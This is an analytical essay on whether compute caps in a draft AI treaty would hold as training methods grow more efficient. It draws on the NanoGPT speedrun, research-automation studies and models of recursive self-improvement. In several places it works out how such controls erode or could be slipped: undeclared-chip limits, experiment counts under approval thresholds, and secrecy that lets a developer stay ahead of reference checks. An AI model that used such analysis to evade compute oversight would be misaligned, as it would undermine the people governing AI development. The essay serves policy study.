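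The highest figures measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, it fits a line through the models that had reached that score with the least training compute at each date. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold in an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement.

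Readers objected that the lines had very different slopes. The compute needed fell about twofold a year at one level, based on two models, and 30,000-fold at another. Newer models may also owe some of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, and models that reason at length shift some of their compute from training to inference. Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, and the calculation leaves out the larger models' training compute. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 60. But one of the sharpest critics forecast that the compute needed for a particular score would fall about 13-fold in the following year, and MIRI's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The two sides largely agreed that the compute needed to reach a given score falls much faster than threefold a year.

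### How long a cap would last

The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The last column is for 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep undeclared under the draft. In 90 days, these chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so training methods would have to become 81 times as efficient before the chips could train a model as good as the example.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap admits the equal of the 10^25 example | Cap admits the equal of a 10^26 model | 16 H100s can train the equal of the example in 90 days |
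|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The faster rates apply at first to a developer trying to match the example model under the cap, because it is catching up and can copy published methods and train on the outputs of models from before the cap. Once it has matched the strongest of those models, it has nothing left to copy, and its progress should slow towards the lower rates.

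Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast the leading models would improve if training compute stopped growing. Those models' scores have risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With compute fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, although the figure could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, a freeze on training compute would slow progress by a little less than half.

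Anthropic's account of its own models suggests that training methods play an even larger role. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in ability in recent years, which fits the company's disclosure that most of its models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家, his colleague McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research into algorithms, so progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

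### Efficiency gains that need large runs

All of these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and a cap would change that. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model spending on compute as also producing better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute slows both sources of progress. Their model assumes that software alone cannot produce runaway progress, so it is not evidence against that possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute accounts for much of the company's recent speed-up that others had credited to AI. However, a cap on single training runs would still allow research compute to grow.

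A cap on single runs would interfere more directly with methods that only help at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods by testing a decade of advances in small experiments. They took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains were also smaller in combination than the individual results suggested. If those results had multiplied together, the modern model would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an older type of network called an LSTM, but it was measured to be 7.9 times as efficient.

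The total at this scale came to about 76, far below 22,000. This includes estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time.

The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If this trend held up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for 2023, even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

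Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that data should grow in step with parameters. This correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023's runs, but helped much less in small runs.

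Together with everything else Gundlach and colleagues tested or took from the literature, these two changes bring the total gain to 3,360-fold. The two changes account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The calculation extends trends from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Still, it explains how progress could look fast in large models and slow in small ones. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the researchers think the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

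Their most useful result for judging a cap is that the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. If developers train a modern type of network at larger and larger scale without changing anything else, its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind with every increase in compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, its advantage stays at a factor of 2. A fixed cap would immediately stop the apparent improvement over the LSTM, since nobody could move to a larger scale, and only new inventions would erode the cap.

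It is unclear how much the measured rates should be lowered. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is small for the figures AI companies probably use internally. If a company compares each new method with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, growth in compute inflates the result only slightly. The public estimates cover much longer periods, so his argument applies less to them. Davidson asks companies to publish their own measurements, which could settle the matter.

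Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on compute would make inventions harder to find, because a method that excels at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. But their own experiment is evidence that small tests can reveal a lot. They found the Transformer's steeper trend with models that had less than a thousandth of the example's parameters, by testing several sizes and comparing the slopes. They already knew what to look for, though, whereas an AI would have to pick out one promising slope among thousands of candidates, many of them misleading.

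A cap of 10^24 FLOP would let developers discover and use methods that need large runs, because it is about 75 times the scale at which the LSTM comparison gives a factor of 352. A cap nearer 10^18 FLOP would exclude most of the gains from those methods.

### A training race on one machine

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much people can improve a training method without large runs. It is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on a single server with eight H100s. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and has to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text held out from training. Contestants publish the code for every record, so the next contestant can start from that code.

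| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, after contestants had applied most of the known tricks. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the ideas that then lowered it had never appeared outside the contest. Individual improvements have become tiny. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes dozens of failed experiments before a change that saved 0.6 seconds.

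METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set by March 2026. Ideas that contestants took directly from existing papers or libraries had sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a further factor of 3, and new inventions by a factor of only 1.6. The fall from 45 minutes overstates the pace of discovery, because much of it came from methods that researchers elsewhere already knew. Training speed roughly doubled from January 2025 to March 2026, a rate of about 1.9 times a year.

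Training time on a fixed machine can also fall without any saving in FLOP, for example when the chips spend less time idle, but such a gain would not weaken a FLOP cap. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that almost all of the contest's progress came from doing less arithmetic, and only a factor of 1.1 from using the chips better. It puts the improvement since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 at about 1.6 times a year, with model size and data held fixed. Better training data might raise that to 2.2 times a year.

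Training costs have fallen faster than this. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that a better model can now be trained for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 10, as Gundlach estimates, the remaining 60-fold reduction works out to a factor of 1.8 each year.

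If training becomes 1.6 times as efficient each year, it would take nearly five years before a model as capable as the example could be trained under a 10^24 cap. The actual time is probably shorter for a cap of this size, because the contest cannot reward methods that help only in large runs. Some of the contest's tricks are useless outside it, but others carry over. One early record introduced Muon, a new rule for updating the weights, which the developers of the much larger Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

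### What AI agents have contributed

AI systems shared the credit with people for each of four of the 77 records. Specialist teams had built all four systems for this kind of research, and METR rated none of the systems' ideas as deep. One system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a fault that people had missed for months. Nobody has disclosed how much direction the systems received or how often they failed. Wang (2026) reported that an automated research system from Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

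General-purpose coding agents have done well in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer, the starting weights and a few settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990.

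People soon did better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 models on the same task in August 2026. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. The published percentages imply that the record was then 2,600 steps. After its first 24 hours the agent still needed 3,010 steps, so most of its progress came from running for longer.

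A cap on the compute used in a single training run could do little to limit this kind of work. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a record attempt uses about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP. An AI could make 40,000 attempts before their combined compute reached 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval for a single run. The draft's ban on research into better training methods might cover such experiments, but inspectors could enforce it only if they knew the experiments were happening.

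Google has used its Gemini models to speed up Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to write many versions of a program, tests each one automatically and builds on the best. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also made a routine for attention up to 32.5% faster.

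A 1% saving on a 90-day training run is less than a day. Faster routines of this kind mainly let chips do the same arithmetic sooner, so they help a developer with too few chips but do not let it train a better model under a FLOP cap. METR (2026) also cautions that reports of such contributions over-represent successes, and that the contributions are hard to compare with human effort.

A method that is faster on paper may also save no compute in practice. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, but no fewer. At the matrix sizes used in training, the overhead of such a method could outweigh the saving.

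### How far efficiency could go

A cap would stop eroding if training methods approached some physical limit, but that limit seems to be far away. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that better software could still save about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. They describe this as a rough research note, and the reasoning goes as follows:

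1. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning.
2. They assumed that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If each of its operations were as useful as one in a brain, human learning would be five orders of magnitude more efficient.
3. The brain is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution designed the brain by blind search under biological constraints. Removing these handicaps might save another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.

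The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. The compute assumed for GPT-6 now looks like more than a capable model needs, given how little most of the Claude models of 2026 used. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could match a person, the gap in the second step would shrink from five orders of magnitude to two, and the total would fall to between 6 and 14.

Even the low end would eventually make any cap vulnerable. Six orders of magnitude below 10^26 FLOP is 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about nine hours. The estimate for the brain happens to equal the cap in MIRI's draft, so a training method as efficient as human learning could produce a model with human-level ability within that cap.

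These limits don't show how quickly training could become more efficient. If efficiency improved threefold a year, saving 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years, and progress might stall long before then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes past gains largely to the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer and the correction in 2022 of a mistake about how to divide compute. That correction can't be repeated, and another invention as important as the Transformer might take two years or twenty.

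### Lowering the cap

Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, they would have to divide the cap by r every year. The table starts from 10^24 FLOP.

| Time since the start | Methods improve 1.6 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 4 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 |
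| 5 years | 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

A lower cap is harder to enforce. If the cap fell threefold a year, it would take a little under two years to drop below what 16 undeclared H100s can do in 90 days. If it fell sixfold a year, it would take 14 months. After five years at the sixfold rate, eight H100s could exceed the cap in half a day. The largest legal new model with the example's proportions would by then have about 360 million parameters, so the rule would also affect university courses and small companies. MIRI proposes restricting research to try to avoid this by slowing the improvement in training methods.

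Regulators would also have to know r. Fixing a schedule in advance is risky when estimates differ this much. If the cap fell threefold a year while methods improved sixfold, the effective compute allowed under the cap would double every year. Regulators could instead retrain a reference model at the cap once or twice a year, using the best methods they knew of, and lower the cap whenever the model scored higher than before.

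Capability scores might give some warning between those tests. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But their method raised an alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, so a regulator that lowered the cap at every alarm would often do so without cause.

Both kinds of check depend on developers revealing their methods or releasing models trained with them. AI companies treat their training methods as trade secrets, and a company could stay ahead of the reference model for as long as it kept an AI's discoveries secret.

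## Estimating whether the search for improvements would run out of compute

Finding a better training method takes compute, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. If AI does the research, running it also takes compute. The hardware that trained the example model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so a developer under a cap might have far more research labour than any company has now, but no more compute for experiments. Many people who doubt that runaway AI progress is possible expect progress to stall at this point, because a vast number of AI researchers would be waiting for a limited number of chips.

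That expectation depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop hopeless ones early. But at some point they may have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Davidson applies one to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, each as a multiple of today's amount. The pace of progress in AI software, also as a multiple of today's, is:

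Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two halves give compute and labour equal shares, so 1% more of either raises today's pace by about 0.5%. The exponent ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other:

ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and compute sets a ceiling on the pace. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace rises towards K × (½)^(1/ρ). If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling at today's compute is 2, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would at most double the pace. If σ is 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 32. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

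A compute limit could also leave a developer with less compute for experiments than it has today. The last column of the table assumes a tenth of today's compute and 100 times the labour.

| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Highest pace with today's compute and unlimited labour | Pace with a tenth of the compute and 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 1.04 |
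| 1 | 0 | No ceiling | 3.2 |

If a regulator cut research compute tenfold, the search would slow to 0.18 of its original pace with an elasticity of 0.5, and a hundredfold increase in labour would raise that only to 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.83, the cut alone would slow the search to 0.28 of its original pace, but the extra labour would bring it back to about where it started.

Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100. Epoch AI has used an estimate for American manufacturing, which corresponds to the second row, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon halt a software explosion. But how much factories need machines is a poor guide to how much an AI lab needs experiments.

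### Two opposite estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each one, they estimated the number of employees, average wage, price of compute and amount of compute used for research.

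Their method relies on how companies react to prices. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips will buy a lot more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The percentage change in compute per employee is the elasticity:

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

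This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. The developer with a tenth of the compute and 100 times the labour would then progress about 33 times as fast as today.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version. As models grow, researchers may have to test ideas in larger experiments, so the useful input may be the number of experiments close in size to the largest training run:

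near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still be a reliable guide. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. In this version the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers would not help without also running more large experiments.

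The two results differ because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and the companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to it, as buyers do when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the more expensive one. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies appear to have spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they cannot replace it.

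The data cannot show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". A later estimate by Epoch AI suggests a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of its research and development compute used for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

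The elasticity matters for more than the pace. Whitfill and Wu also use it to work out when self-improvement would run away without any new hardware. They assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to:

A^φ × F^λ

F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A.

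If σ is above 1, research effort keeps growing too, and progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1. Earlier studies found this possible, though their evidence was mixed. If σ is below 1, scarce compute caps F, and progress explodes only when φ alone exceeds 1. If φ were that high, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even their second version gives little support to a cap on single training runs. Such a cap limits the size of the largest run, which is the denominator in the definition of near-frontier experiments. Suppose a developer has 10^26 FLOP a year for research. If it is preparing to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, it can run one full-size experiment a year. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it can run 100 experiments at the largest size allowed. To make large experiments scarce, a limit would have to cover the developer's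 total compute.

### Davidson's case that compute binds less

Davidson thinks ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He gives several reasons to expect ρ to be higher than in manufacturing, some much stronger than others.

He first points out that the economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. The median guess was six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, an elasticity of 0.5 is too low, because it would limit the speedup to a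 factor of two. But the eight researchers were guessing about a situation none of them has seen.

Elasticity estimates tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, but some of that reorganisation would take compute, because learning which small experiments predict the results of large ones requires running both.

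Davidson's most important argument is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If the improvement also halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, both inputs double. The pace in the formula then doubles whatever the elasticity, so compute does not become more limiting.

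Sceptics reply that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and that better algorithms do not let them run more of these. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale weakens this answer. If much of the measured progress came from using known methods in larger runs, the invention of new methods could have slowed without anyone noticing.

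He also points out that AI can improve by several routes, and a compute bottleneck would have to block all of them. It probably wouldn't block scaffolds and small fine-tunes, although their gains may level off.

His remaining argument depends on intuition. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled labour, he thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

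Within Davidson's range for ρ, a bottleneck would be hard to predict from earlier progress. If labour grew a thousandfold with compute held at today's level, the pace would rise about 10-fold with ρ at −0.2 and 32-fold with ρ at 0. If labour grew 100,000-fold, the pace would rise about 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. Davidson defines a software explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware. He puts the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. Forethought labels the analysis a rough research note.

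These estimates assume that compute stays at today's level. Cutting compute would lower the ceiling in proportion, so with a tenth of the compute, a ceiling of 32 would become 3.2.

### How much compute past inventions took

Past AI research provides a check that doesn't depend on a formula. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, it adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The last column of the table converts some of these totals into time on a server with eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

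| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| AdamW | Decides how far to adjust each weight | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | Relates each token to the others through attention | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network at a steady scale | 1.4 × 10^20 | 12 hours |
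| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.2 days |

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

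Barnett asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have remained possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and also about half if each had been limited to hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

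The share doesn't measure how valuable the surviving half would have been, because a minor tweak counts as much as the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a large part of the past decade's progress. The Transformer would easily have been possible under the hardware limit, since its developers used one machine with eight chips far slower than H100s.

Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. Researchers without enough compute for all that might never have found the idea or trusted it. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it. Under a strict limit, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

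Among the innovations that took a significant amount of compute, total compute per project rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median project in 2028 would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a limit well below that might slow research noticeably. Part of the growth may have occurred only because researchers use whatever hardware they have.

Barnett works at MIRI, and his results help explain why its draft treaty restricts research as well as compute. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of these innovations, and the draft would let anyone keep 16 undeclared.

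### When improvement sustains itself

A limit on compute might slow self-improvement without stopping it from feeding on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, looked for the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if:

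return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the first factor at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second factor is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, and it must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so the loop would be strong enough if Anthropic's research became 15% more productive when staff switched from one to the other.

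To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was barely useful for speeding up engineering when it came out in early 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, that is:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

The three factors then multiply to about 0.56. Each improvement would lead to another a little over half as large, so the effect would die away. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they see evidence that each new point has been adding more to research than the last, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

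A compute limit would affect the middle factor. If experiments are scarce, a more capable AI researcher adds less, and the factor falls. How far it falls depends on the same unknown elasticity.

They also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training runs are large enough to use them. Capability would then level off once compute stopped growing, however much research the AI did. But researchers may have found so many methods that need large runs because they expected to have the compute for them. Academic laboratories, which have little compute, already work on methods suited to small runs. An AI that had to improve itself with fixed compute might do the same, and its progress could still be rapid.

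An AI may run out of ideas before it runs out of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun in which AI agents found some improvements cheaply, then made almost no progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run on inference and experiments. People kept finding improvements, for roughly $2,500 in labour per 1% gain in speed. More compute would have helped those agents little, although better models might get further.

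In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the threshold takes the form of a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / h

Here, *a* is how much a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The formula does not include compute. In Burtsev's basic model, more compute speeds up progress but does not change whether gains compound, so a cap would only slow progress.

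That result follows from assuming that compute multiplies the pace of research without affecting a or χ. He notes that a shortage of experimental capacity can lower χ, because ideas that nobody can test never reach the next model. A tight enough limit could therefore push R below 1.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast improvements compound. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most about fivefold in a year, no matter how many chips the developer has. Proposals for waiting periods between models try to use this limit.

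Whitfill and colleagues are at the opposite end of the debate from Davidson, because their model treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. They predict the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of task length. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows late in the decade, they expect AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033. If compute kept growing at its past rate, AI would reach that point in 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

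A cap would be harsher than the slowdown they studied. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms in their model would keep improving, but at a percentage rate that kept falling.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Companies report that AI does a large share of the work. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

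Anthropic also gives every model it releases the same test, which is to make a program that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how slow the program was at the start, so the result does not mean that real training runs could speed up 52-fold.

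Claude's judgement is improving more slowly. Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 points in sessions where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

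OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI also says it is making good progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

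Faster coding speeds up AI development less than it speeds up coding itself. Anthropic says that people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because research also needs compute for experiments and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. Thomas Kwa of METR is more optimistic about individual researchers. He argues that an eightfold increase in code implies they get more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

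The best outside evidence on a whole company comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 key employees. METR published the results on 5 November 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

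AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's rough estimate is 80%, which it considers very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model claimed on average to be 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because it came from quick Slack polls and concerned individual productivity rather than the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in a review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions.

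The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says revealing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would worsen the risks. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is contributing.

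The factor of two should be treated with caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Nathan Lambert's objection that AI agents are good at raising a single score, but not at making a model more useful overall, applies to this index. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years that METR used for comparison. thezvi concedes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with little change in the rate of progress before or after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models, which METR could see, rule that out.

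Even so, the acceleration came earlier than most forecasters expected. In a survey described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Professional forecasters with strong records gave 8%. A doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress by late 2026 is a smaller speedup on a different measure, but it makes the 8% estimate look too low.

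### Why a growing company is a poor test of a cap

METR saw no significant bottleneck, in compute for experiments or anything else, that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. It was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The finding also concerns a company that can keep adding chips, which a compute limit would prevent.

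METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic's training compute starting to grow faster. But compute can contribute a great deal even when it grows at its usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company's compute for experiments also grows 3.3-fold while its research labour, including AI, grows tenfold. The first row of the table gives the resulting pace, using the formula with equal shares. The other rows give the pace if compute stays the same or falls.

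| Compute for experiments | Research labour | Pace if σ is 0.5 | Pace if σ is 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 10 times | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Unchanged | 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Unchanged | 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 |
| One tenth | 1,000 times | 0.2 | 1.5 |

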